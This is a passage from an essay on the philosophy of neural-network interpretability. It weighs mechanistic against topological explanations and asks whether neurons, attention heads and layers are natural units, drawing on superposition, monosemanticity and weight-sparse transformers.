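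1. The rock changes slightly all the time, so it is in a different physical state every minute. Call these states $s_1$ to $s_6$.
2. Define "green" as being in $s_1$ or $s_4$, "amber" as being in $s_2$ or $s_5$, and "red" as being in $s_3$ or $s_6$.
3. The rock then goes through green, amber and red twice in six minutes, just as the traffic light does.

If this were enough, it would be empty to say that a brain or a laptop runs a particular program. Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the definitions describe only what the rock happened to do. To run the program, the rock would also have to make the right transitions from states it was never in. This is an interventionist sort of requirement because it concerns what would happen if someone put the system into another state.

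Chalmers recognised that this demand wasn't strict enough. A rock containing a clock and a dial could meet it for automata without inputs, and a system that also recorded its inputs could meet it for many automata with inputs. He therefore also required a separate part of the system for each component of the computation's state.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem is close to the case that worried Chalmers. Under its second assumption, the network keeps a complete record of its inputs, and the match holds under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. Each variable also has its own coordinate, but the coordinates are separate only in the map. Each one encodes the whole input, and changing one may change every neuron in the layer. Chalmers's requirement excludes them if "separate part" means something like a neuron.

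The new mechanists would also exclude these coordinates, because they want to know what each part does, and the only way to describe what one of these coordinates does would be to recite the lookup table. Requiring real parts is therefore a good defence against the claim that every network runs every algorithm, but it is less useful for choosing between a few serious candidates. In the XOR experiments, separate variables corresponded to separate sets of neurons, which most people would count as parts, and two algorithms still matched the network perfectly.

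Asking about activities can help once everyone agrees on the parts. In the hand-built XOR network, $h_1$ adds up the inputs with weights 3 and 2 on any reading. Swaps show that the final answer depends only on whether $h_1$ is above 0, not on whether it is 2, 3 or 5. A mechanist can therefore say that the neuron computes a weighted sum and that the rest of the network uses it as a sign that at least one input is 1. This description removes the ambiguity, which was in the labels.

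The three-neuron example is harder because the dispute there is about which parts the network has. A researcher who starts from neurons will say that $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output and that $h_2$ does nothing until a patch wakes it up. Another researcher might start from directions instead, and describe the same network with $v = h_1 + h_2$, $w = h_1 - h_2$ and $h_3$. Since $2h_2 = v - w$, the output is

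$$y = v - w + h_3$$

On an ordinary input, these parts all equal $x$. The first and third each raise the output by $x$, and the second lowers it by $x$. Patching $v$ now seems unremarkable, because it changes a part that was already active without changing $w$, which normally cancels it. Whether the combined direction is an illusion or a real contributor therefore depends on whether the parts are taken to be the neurons or $v$, $w$ and $h_3$. Both descriptions predict the correct output for every input and every intervention, so a mechanist needs an independent reason to prefer one of them.

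## Explaining by the pattern of connections

A *topological explanation* explains a system's behaviour by citing the pattern of connections in it, whatever the connected things are. Researchers who can't agree on a neural network's parts could try to explain its behaviour this way. Philosophers have argued about such explanations in ecology and neuroscience since about 2010, and some now propose them for neural networks.

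### The bridges of Königsberg

In eighteenth-century Königsberg, seven bridges connected two islands and the two banks of the river Pregel. People wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler proved that none could. A walker who passes through a piece of land arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so each visit uses two bridges. Only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. But all four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number, with five bridges on one island and three on each of the others.

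In graph theory, the pieces of land are nodes, the bridges are edges, and the number of edges at a node is its degree. A connected graph has a path that uses every edge exactly once if and only if zero or two of its nodes have an odd degree. An eighth bridge between any two of the four pieces of land would have made the walk possible, because only two nodes would still have had an odd degree.

*Distinguishing topological and causal explanation* (Ross, 2020) describes three features that philosophers find distinctive about this kind of explanation. It doesn't matter whether the bridges are wood or steel. The graph contains no information about time, which a causal explanation needs. Anyone who knows the layout can derive the answer mathematically, whereas finding out whether a gene causes a disease takes experiments.

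Philippe Huneman argued in 2010 that some explanations in ecology have the same form. His example, as Ross summarizes it, is a food web in which a few species have many connections and most have very few. Such a web tends to survive random extinctions because they usually hit a species with few connections. If one species interacts with nine others that don't interact with each other, a random extinction spares the central species nine times out of ten, and the remaining species stay connected. Huneman thinks only the number and overall shape of the connections matter, not whether one species eats another or lives on it as a parasite, so he concludes that the explanation doesn't need a mechanism.

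The mathematics in this case only covers whether the graph stays connected. The claim that a real ecosystem collapses when its graph becomes disconnected is empirical, and defending it would require studying how the species affect each other.

### Whether the pattern needs a mechanism

Kostić, in *Topological Explanations*, proposes four conditions under which $a$'s having property $F$ explains why $b$ has property $G$:

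1. $a$ has $F$, which is a topological property.
2. $b$ has $G$, which is an empirical property.
3. If $a$ had had a different property $F'$ instead of $F$, $b$ would have had $G'$ instead of $G$.
4. The fact that $a$ has $F$ answers the question of why $b$ has $G$.

For example, an infection may spread quickly because the contacts in a population form a *small-world network*. In such a network, people's contacts tend to know each other, but a few long-range links keep the average path between two people short. With a more regular pattern of contacts, the infection would spread more slowly.

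Mechanists can argue that many such explanations are mechanistic. In *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, Kostić and Khalifa accept that the small-world wiring of a worm's nervous system explains mechanistically why information travels through it efficiently. The nodes are neurons, the edges are the contacts between them, and their arrangement is responsible for a property of the whole system.

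Their counterexample is a study of the macaque cortex by Adachi and colleagues. Activity in some pairs of brain regions rises and falls together even though nerve fibres connect them only through a third region. Adachi and colleagues wanted to explain how much these indirect connections contribute to synchrony across the cortex. They simulated thousands of random networks and found that the best predictor was how often certain three-region patterns occurred in the whole network. Networks that matched the real cortex in this respect did far better than networks that matched it in clustering or other properties.

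Kostić and Khalifa deny that this is a mechanistic explanation. The count includes groups of regions with no causal connection to the synchronised pairs, and the model implies that changing only those groups would still change the result. The explanation also accounts for the behaviour of the parts by a property of the whole network, the reverse of what mechanists usually do. But the implication about unconnected groups comes from a statistical relationship across simulated networks, which is weak evidence about what would happen if someone altered only those groups in a real brain. If the result did not change, the count would be the wrong variable to cite.

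Some mechanists reply that topology is just an abstract description of a mechanism's organisation. Kostić and Khalifa answer that if organisation can explain something on its own, their opponents have conceded the point. This part of the dispute seems to be mostly about how to use the word "mechanistic".

Carl Craver raised a more substantial objection in 2016. He applied the mapping requirement to brain networks and argued that a graph explains only if its nodes stand for working parts and its edges for interactions between them. In Kostić's account of the argument, the nodes in many brain-imaging studies are merely "conveniently measurable units of brain tissue", and the edges are correlations. Such a graph may be good evidence about the brain, but it explains it no more than a barometer explains a storm. Kostić replies that the likelihood of an epileptic seizure rises with the average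 synchrony between regions, and that synchrony can vary while the physical connections stay the same. This doesn't answer the objection, because a barometer reading also tracks the likelihood of a storm. To answer it, someone would have to change the synchrony and see whether the seizures changed too.

Craver and Mark Povich also objected that topological reasoning works equally well backwards. If someone had crossed each of the seven bridges exactly once, we could infer that at most two places had an odd number of bridges, but the walk wouldn't explain the layout. Kostić's conditions correctly exclude the reversed explanation, since what someone did isn't a topological property, but they leave open why explanations should run from topology to behaviour.

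### When the connections are causal

Ross rejects the assumption that topological explanations can't be causal. One of her examples is the immune system, where many different signals converge on one type of cell, the CD4+ T cell. These cells then trigger many different responses. Biologists call this arrangement a bow tie, with the T cells as the knot. Disabling these cells shuts the whole system down.

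The T cells are the weak point because every signal has to pass through them on its way to a response. Counting connections wouldn't identify them, because another node could have more. Identifying them requires knowing which way the arrows point, so the explanation is causal. It is also topological, because it works for any system with the same arrangement, such as one-way roads that all lead through a single checkpoint. Ross suggests a separate test for each label. An explanation is topological if the topology explains the outcome, and causal if the link between the pattern and the outcome is empirical rather than purely mathematical.

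A bypass around the T cells would have made the immune system less fragile. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are somewhat like this bypass, so one can explain topologically why removing the main name mover heads does so little damage. But researchers had to intervene on individual heads before they could draw the graph.

### Rabiza's case for deep networks

Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, argues that mechanistic explanation has limits in large networks. Explaining a system by taking it apart works best when each part behaves much the same whatever the others are doing. In a large network, he argues, each component depends on so many others that the number of interactions to track becomes enormous, and success with toy models doesn't guarantee success at scale. Topological properties avoid this problem by describing the network as a whole.

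The accounts of the Mary sentence and the Dallas prompt have gaps, which lends this some support. But they also show that researchers can take apart a narrow behaviour without taking apart the whole model. Even if decomposition fails, a summary of the whole network may not explain what its parts could not.

Rabiza's simplest case comes from 2014 work by Chris Olah. A network has to sort numbers into class A, which runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B, which runs from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A single hidden unit whose output always rises with its input can stretch or squeeze the number line but can't change the order of the points. Class A therefore stays between the two halves of class B, and no single cut-off separates them. With two hidden units, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and the network can output "A" when only the first is on.

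This is a proof, like Euler's, and Rabiza rightly says that it needs no experiment. But it depends on what the unit computes as well as the number of units. If a single hidden unit squared its input, class A would give values of at most 1/9 and class B at least 4/9, so a cut-off at 1/4 would separate them. The same graph can therefore succeed or fail depending on what one unit computes, whereas the Königsberg walk is impossible whatever the bridges are made of. The proof also explains only failure, because a second unit makes success possible but training still has to find suitable weights.

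The other studies measure more elaborate properties. In 2019 Stier and Granitzer generated 10,000 random network architectures with 50 to 500 nodes and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy was higher in networks whose nodes varied more in *eccentricity*, a node's distance from the node furthest from it. In a chain of five nodes, the eccentricity is 4 at each end and 2 in the middle. Rabiza suggests that high variance means a mixture of short routes, which make training easier, and long ones, which allow more steps of processing. That is plausible, but random graphs differ in many other ways too. To show that the variance itself matters, researchers would have to change it while keeping the size and other properties fixed, much as Adachi and colleagues did in their simulations.

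Rabiza also counts shapes in data and weights as topological properties, even though they aren't patterns of connections. *Persistent homology* finds clusters, loops and cavities in a set of points and measures the range of scales over which each one lasts. Gabrielsson and Carlsson applied it to the first-layer filters of image classifiers, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across an image. Treated as points, these filters form a loop, because they detect edges at different angles and an edge rotated all the way round returns to where it started. Networks whose filters formed a clearer loop did better on new data.

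Gabrielsson and Carlsson also trained three versions of a network on handwritten digits: one with its first-layer filters fixed to an ideal loop, one with random fixed filters, and one that learned its own. When tested on a different set of digit images, the version with the ideal loop did substantially better than the other two. Rabiza considers this one of the clearest cases in the literature, though he notes that nobody has tested what happens when a network loses a loop it has already learned.

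A mechanist would also notice that the experiment can't show whether the loop or the edge detection helped, because the ideal filters formed a loop and each of them detected an edge. Shuffling the pixels of every filter in the same way would test this. The distances between the filters would stay the same, so the loop would survive, but the filters would no longer detect edges. If the advantage disappeared, it must have come from the edge detection.

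Corneanu and colleagues (2020) built a graph from the correlations between neurons' activations and used the cavities in it to estimate a network's accuracy on new images. Their estimates required no test images and had errors between 4.6% and 8.45%. The method could be useful in practice, but Craver's objection applies to it because the edges are only correlations and nobody changed the cavities to see whether accuracy changed.

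The most direct interventions are on networks that take a graph as input. For example, a network might predict from a graph of friendships that someone will play basketball. A method called CF-GNNExplainer searches for the smallest set of connections whose deletion changes such a prediction, then runs the network again to check. This gives good evidence for an explanation of a single output. But the friendships are part of the input, so the explanation is closer to showing how an edit to the input changes the output than to describing how the network is organised.

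Rabiza concludes that many of these accounts are only "candidate explanations", because they establish a correlation without showing that the outcome depends on the topology. He adds that changing one topological property usually changes several others, so it is hard to intervene on just one, even in software.

### What the graph of a language model predicts

None of these cases involves a transformer language model. Training changed GPT-2 small's weights but not its graph of nodes and arrows. The model couldn't complete the Mary sentence before training, so the graph alone can't explain why the trained model prefers "Mary".

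The pattern of connections can explain why a model cannot do some things. Suppose someone stopped the final "to" from attending to any earlier position, in every layer. Changing the names could no longer affect the scores for the next word, because information moves between positions only through attention. This is true for every sentence and every setting of the weights. The graph also limits which circuits are possible. The longest route in the Mary circuit passes through four heads, from a previous-token head to a name mover. Each head has to be in a later layer than the one before it, so no model with fewer than four layers could contain that route.

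These are causal topological explanations in Ross's sense. They predict exactly which interventions will have no effect, but not how large the effects of other interventions will be or which name the model will output.

A summary of the whole network, such as the variance in eccentricity, is even less help in explaining a particular output. It has the same value when John gives the drink as when Mary does, so it can't be what makes the answer "Mary" in one case and "John" in the other. It could still help explain why one architecture is more accurate than another. To explain individual answers, a graph would have to include weights or activations that change with the prompt, which would make it very similar to the attribution graphs that Anthropic's researchers draw.

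### Different parts, same behaviour

*Multiple realisation* means that different underlying parts can produce the same behaviour. Philosophers of mind have used the idea to argue that creatures with quite different brains could share a mental state, in which case describing one kind of brain could not define that state in general. Self-repair suggests that something similar happens within a single language model, since other layers can restore much of an answer when researchers ablate one. If so, an account that names particular layers describes only one way of producing the answer. It may fail for a damaged copy of the model and will probably fail for a different model. An explanation that covers all these cases has to cite something they share, and defenders of topological explanation think a pattern of connections is a good candidate.

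A list of heads in GPT-2 small won't carry over to another model, but someone who wants to know why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" doesn't need an explanation that covers other models. Self-repair is also weaker evidence for multiple realisation than it seems, because much of the compensation is a fixed response that existed before the damage. A mechanist can therefore describe it as part of the same mechanism.

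Mechanists can also generalise by naming roles instead of heads. The steps of the Mary circuit, for example, form a schema that different heads could fill in different models. Ross makes the related point that a pattern shared by physically different systems can still be causal. The immune system and a freight yard in Bologna both have a bow-tie pattern, and in both cases the explanation is that everything has to go through one place.

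An explanation that cites the pattern of connections isn't guaranteed to generalise better than one that cites the parts, because different patterns can produce the same behaviour, just as different parts can. The tiny XOR network contained 85 circuits that could each give every right answer on their own. When a backup route takes over in a language model, the active heads and the pattern of connections both change, so explanations that cite the original heads and explanations that cite the original pattern both fail. For each behaviour, researchers would have to check whether the models that show it are more alike in their wiring or in the steps they carry out.

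*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. This taxonomy separates an explanation's level of organisation from its generality, whereas people who argue from multiple realisation tend to treat a description of the whole network as automatically more general. The paper applies the taxonomy to research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, and on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

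An explanation of accuracy in terms of eccentricity would describe the whole network and would be meant to cover many networks. The Mary circuit describes heads in one model. But an explanation's level doesn't determine its scope. The fact that a head can't attend to later positions is about single components, yet it is true of every model built like GPT-2. A complete map of one trained model's weights describes the whole network but may be true of no other model.

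## Whether neurons, attention heads and layers are natural units

The three-neuron network in the discussion of rival explanations has two descriptions, one in terms of neurons and one in terms of combined directions, and both predict the right output under every intervention. Anyone who prefers one needs a reason to think that its parts are *natural units*, meaning that the divisions between them exist in the network and don't just reflect how a researcher chose to describe it. Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious candidates, but their boundaries in the code may not match the boundaries between the functions the network performs.

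### Tests for a natural unit

In 1962 Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the components within each part interact much more strongly with each other than with components of other parts. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions within them. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so for short periods each room behaves almost as if the others weren't there. Rooms are therefore natural units for explaining how heat moves through the building, much more so than the partitioned spaces within them.

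The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed that we have more reason to believe in something if several independent methods detect it, because they are unlikely to share the same error. The Golgi apparatus passed this test once microscopists and biochemists had both found it.

Researchers commonly apply three more tests to units in networks. It should be possible to change one unit without changing the others, the unit should play the same role on different inputs, and a short description should be enough to explain what it does. A candidate can pass some of these tests and fail others, so the question of whether it is natural may not have a yes-or-no answer.

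### The carving objection

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the new mechanists cannot say which division into parts is right. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter at one end when exposed to it at the other. The textbook explanation describes membranes, channels and ions. She contrasts it with an explanation that cuts the cell into four chunks of roughly equal length. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter. This second explanation is true and gives the causes in the right order, but it is a bad explanation.

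We can group the twelve layers of GPT-2 small in the same way. The Mary sentence changes the state of layers 0 to 2, which changes the state of layers 3 to 5, then of layers 6 to 8, and finally of layers 9 to 11, which make "Mary" the more probable name.

Franklin-Hall checks the quarter-neurons against Craver's requirements for real parts:

- Scientists should be able to detect a part with independent devices. But devices detect the properties of quarter-neurons just as well as those of channels. An electron micrograph shows how dense the material is in each region, and a scientist then decides which regions to count as parts.
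- Scientists should be able to manipulate a part in order to change something else, which is easy to do with a quarter of a neuron.
- A part should exist under normal conditions and not only in a contrived experiment, and the quarters do.
- A part should have a stable cluster of properties. If a little stability is enough, the quarters pass. If only the most stable parts count, proteins fail, because most of them lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and we are left with fundamental physics.

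She also tries a compromise on stability, in which the properties that matter for the behaviour must last at least as long as the behaviour does. An ion channel, for example, must open in every condition in which the neuron works. But a quarter-neuron also has to pass the signal on whenever the neuron works, so it meets this requirement too. Mutual manipulability doesn't exclude it either, because changing the quarter changes the neuron's output and stimulating the neuron changes the quarter.

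One reply is that the good parts are those that competent scientists use. Franklin-Hall rejects this because it describes what scientists do without explaining why they are right to do it. Williams and colleagues have a better policy, which is to judge a division by how useful it is for a given purpose, but Franklin-Hall could still ask why some divisions are more useful than others.

Near-decomposability gives a more informative answer. A cut through the middle of a nerve fibre separates stretches of membrane that affect each other as strongly as neighbouring stretches within a quarter do. By contrast, the atoms of an ion channel are bonded to each other much more tightly than to their surroundings. Requiring a short description also counts against the quarters, because each contains much the same machinery as the whole cell, so explaining how it passes the signal on takes nearly as long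 as explaining the cell. Both points apply to the quarters of GPT-2 small. But neither test sets a threshold for how much stronger the internal interactions must be or how short the description must be. Franklin-Hall concludes that the mechanists' account is incomplete, not that it is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that stability is a useful guide in networks. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that more stable units tended to have a more consistent meaning, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and sparse autoencoder. These units were learned features, so the finding may not apply to neurons or attention heads.

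### What interpretability researchers ask of a unit

Mueller and colleagues compare candidate units by how fine-grained they are, whether they are causal bottlenecks (places an influence has to pass through), and whether they are native to the model or learned on top of it. They think the best choice depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know where something happens can test every layer or head in turn. Someone with a hypothesis about an intermediate variable can search for a set of directions that carries it. For someone without a hypothesis, Mueller and colleagues suggest starting with fine-grained learned directions.

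Many researchers want units to be *monosemantic*, or to have a single meaning. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, presented at ICML in 2026, they use at least five criteria for this:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the computation.
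- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

Suppose a neuron is active only on "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo". These inputs are coherent and easy to describe, but the neuron doesn't reliably detect capital cities because it misses most of them. If one later attention head uses the neuron's output to predict the name of a country and another uses it to predict a verb, the neuron also has two causal roles.

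The paper argues that a unit has to meet only two conditions to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single causally relevant variable, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The 256 dimensions that Geiger and colleagues found in BERT show why both conditions are needed, because they worked perfectly as one variable but also split almost perfectly into two. The proposal is sensible, but the researcher chooses the level of detail, so two careful people could disagree about whether a unit is monosemantic.

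*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that the meaning of the whole must follow from the meanings of its parts and how they are connected. The description of each part must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen error. Describing an attention head as "a mathematical function" is accurate but doesn't meet this second requirement, because nobody could reconstruct the head from it.

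Among the divisions that meet this standard, they prefer the one with the shortest description. The part of the cost that depends only on the model is

$$L^{\text{rep}} = L(D) + \sum_f L(f)$$

where $L(D)$ is the length of the wiring diagram and $L(f)$ is the length of the description of component $f$. If GPT-2 small is one big component, the wiring costs almost nothing but the description has to include all the weights. If every multiplication is a component, each is trivial but the diagram is enormous. A good division is somewhere in between. A short description in this sense may still be hard for people to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues add a second cost for interpreting the components. It depends on who is doing the interpreting, and nobody has a general way to measure it.

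### Why neurons are special and residual coordinates are not

An MLP block takes the normalised residual stream $r$, computes the neuron activations $h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,r)$, and adds $W_{\text{out}}\,h$ to the stream. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's input separately, which ties the computation to individual neurons.

Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. Their activations are (1, 0), and rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). If we instead rotate the inputs first, they become (1.41, 0), and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The results differ, so replacing the two neurons with rotated versions would change what the network computes. Researchers call the neurons a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions.

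The residual stream has no such axes. Every component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by addition. If we rotate the stream with a matrix $R$, we can rotate everything written to it in the same way, and replace every reading matrix $W$ with $WR^{\top}$. Since

$$(WR^{\top})(Rr) = Wr$$

every head and neuron then receives what it received before, and the logits stay the same. (Layer normalisation complicates this slightly, but one can absorb the parts that treat coordinates differently into the neighbouring matrices.) As far as the architecture is concerned, then, coordinate 300 of the residual stream is no more natural than a random direction. Training methods that adjust each coordinate separately may still make some of them stand out.

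Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of any activation vector, including an MLP block's output. That output goes straight into the residual stream, so its coordinates aren't privileged. Two studies of "neurons" can therefore be about quite different things.

### Three features in two dimensions

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, but there may be too many features for each to have its own neuron. *Superposition* means storing more features than a layer has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

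The simplest example has three features and two dimensions. Give the features directions 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The network stores the features by adding up the directions of the active ones, each multiplied by how active it is. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so when only $A$ is active, at 1, the readings for $B$ and $C$ are both −0.5. A ReLU turns these negative readings into 0, which makes all three readings exactly right. The same is true when only $B$ or only $C$ is active.

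| Active features | Readings for $A$, $B$, $C$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| $A$ at 1, $B$ at 0.5 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two active features, the interference lowers readings that should be positive, and ReLU can't remove it. When $A$ and $B$ are both fully active, each reading is half its true value. When $B$ is half as active as $A$, $B$'s reading is zero. When all three features are fully active, their directions cancel and all three readings are zero.

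Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that activate at least one feature activate more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to 57%. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for many more directions that barely overlap. A model can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active on a given input.

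In the example, the first stored number changes whenever any of the three features is active, so it doesn't show on its own which one is active. If features share neurons like this, many neurons will be *polysemantic*, or active on several unrelated kinds of input. Changing such a neuron also disturbs every feature stored along it, so a researcher can manipulate the neuron separately but not the functions it contributes to.

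### Measurements of neurons

Researchers can measure the mixing exactly in a toy model, because they choose the features themselves. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) scores neuron $i$ by its strongest response to any one feature, divided by the sum of its positive responses to all of them:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0,\, a_{ij})}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the neuron's activation when feature $j$ is the only active one. The original formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron never responds. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores almost 1. One that responds at 1 to one feature and at 0.5 to two others scores 0.5. In a network with 1,024 neurons, a distinct group scored 1, so some neurons in a layer can be natural units even if others aren't. Computing this score for a language model requires knowing the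 model's features first.

The evidence from trained language models is less precise. In its 2023 summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Its researchers divided that model's 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 learned features, and a person who didn't know which was which rated the features as much more interpretable than the neurons. Mueller and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2020 study of an image-generating network, in which switching particular neurons off removed trees and windows from the images and switching them on added them.

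For a while, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong unit for circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this was partly because earlier comparisons used the wrong values, treating the outputs of MLP blocks as neurons. They used the activations inside the blocks instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

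The task was subject–verb agreement, for example preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by estimated influence on the difference between the two verbs' logits, using 300 pairs of sentences, and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. With a better way of estimating influence, keeping only about 200 of the model's over 450,000 neurons and setting the rest to their averages preserved nearly all of the difference, while setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

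Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat version of the model answers the question about Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in a different model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. A single neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 questions about different cities, and changing it was usually enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

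This is strong evidence that neurons are adequate for locating and controlling some behaviours. Unlike learned features, they also leave no error to account for. But a small circuit only means that few neurons matter for this task, and those neurons may also do other things. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

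The descriptions are uncertain. Another language model wrote them, and Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure. Even a circuit of a few hundred neurons doesn't yet provide a short explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they selected connections as well as neurons on the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the gap.

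### Attention heads

Attention heads have clearer boundaries than neurons. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices and its own softmax, so giving one position more weight leaves less for the others. Heads in the same layer don't affect each other while they compute, and they affect the rest of the network only by adding to the residual stream. This is close to what Simon had in mind, with a lot of interaction inside the unit and a narrow channel to the outside.

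The architecture fixes the boundary of an attention head, but the coordinates inside the head have no special status. If we rotate a head's queries and keys in the same way, every dot product between them stays the same, and so do the attention weights.

It is harder to say whether a head has one role. Mueller and colleagues report that some heads specialise in grammatical relations, some in linking words that refer to the same thing, and others in long-range dependencies. But they conclude that heads are "almost always polysemantic", and that a head's activations aren't enough to find out everything it does. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and can do far more than 144 things, so most heads must either have several roles or have one that we can only describe very generally.

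Heads in the Mary circuit illustrate both possibilities. The evidence for a single role is strongest for the name movers. Wang and colleagues found them through their effect on the output, then confirmed from their weights that they copy names, which is the kind of independent support Wimsatt asked for. The induction heads seem to perform one operation that the network uses in two ways, to continue a repeated sequence in ordinary text and to provide a pointer in the Mary sentence. A mechanist could reasonably call that one activity with two roles. The S-inhibition heads carry separate signals about a name and its position, and an intervention can reverse one signal without the other, so these heads are not the smallest units in the circuit.

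Researchers can change one head at a time, but the effect may reveal little about what that head normally does, because backup heads can compensate for the change. Mueller and colleagues note that philosophers call such cases *preemption*, in which one component matters only when another, which would have done the job, is missing. The head is still a part, but preemption makes it harder to use separate manipulation as a test for parts.

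### Layers

Layers do badly on nearly every test except ease of use. The neurons within an MLP block never affect each other, because the network computes them all at once from the same input, and the same is true of the heads within an attention step. The only interaction inside a layer is that the MLP block reads what the attention step has just written, and it reads the contributions of all earlier layers from the same stream. A layer is therefore a group of components that happen to run at about the same stage, without the kind of wall that Simon's rooms have.

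The roles of the heads in the Mary circuit don't follow layer boundaries. Two of the three name movers are in layer 9, and the third is in layer 10 with one of the negative name movers. Removing layer 10 would remove both a head that helps and one that hinders, so the net effect wouldn't show what either head does.

Gauderis and colleagues see no guarantee that the boundaries between layers match the units of computation. Many thin layers or a few wide ones can often compute the same function, so the depth of a network is partly an implementation choice.

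Layers are still useful for a first search, since a model has few of them and even slow methods can test each one. The full residual stream between two layers, at all positions, is a good place to divide the computation into earlier and later stages, because all the information later layers receive about the prompt has to pass through it. Mueller and colleagues consider layers too opaque to explain much, since we can know that a layer contains some information without knowing how the network stores or uses it.

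### Training a network so that its parts separate

If ordinary training mixes functions together, a different kind of training might keep them apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which almost all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

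Sparsity also makes those coordinates privileged. Rotating an ordinary model's residual stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change its output, but doing the same to a sparse model would fill its weight matrices with nonzero numbers and violate the sparsity constraint it was trained under.

The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote twenty simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task while the rest of the model was held at its average values. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary ("dense") model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

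One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value.
3. At the last position the head's query is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the type of mark to the output.

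The whole circuit has twelve nodes and nine connections. It is close to an ideal mechanistic explanation, because we can name what each part does and the arrangement of the parts explains the result. It also suggests that a whole head is too large a unit, since the circuit depends on one channel for matching and one for copying.

We can estimate how separate the parts are by counting their connections. The two neurons and two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. In a second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, six channels have 283 connections, and the components that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. The researchers think they could have found the first circuit without choosing the task in advance, but probably not the second.

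The nesting circuit averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. On new inputs with long lists, the model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the two kinds of model solve the task in similar ways, though different methods could also fail on the same input.

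*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that the same isn't true of dense models, where one weight can contribute differently to many circuits.

Gao and colleagues found that even with this training, some nodes had a single meaning across all the training text but others didn't, especially in circuits for harder tasks. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail because those circuits seemed simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect them to compete with the best language models.

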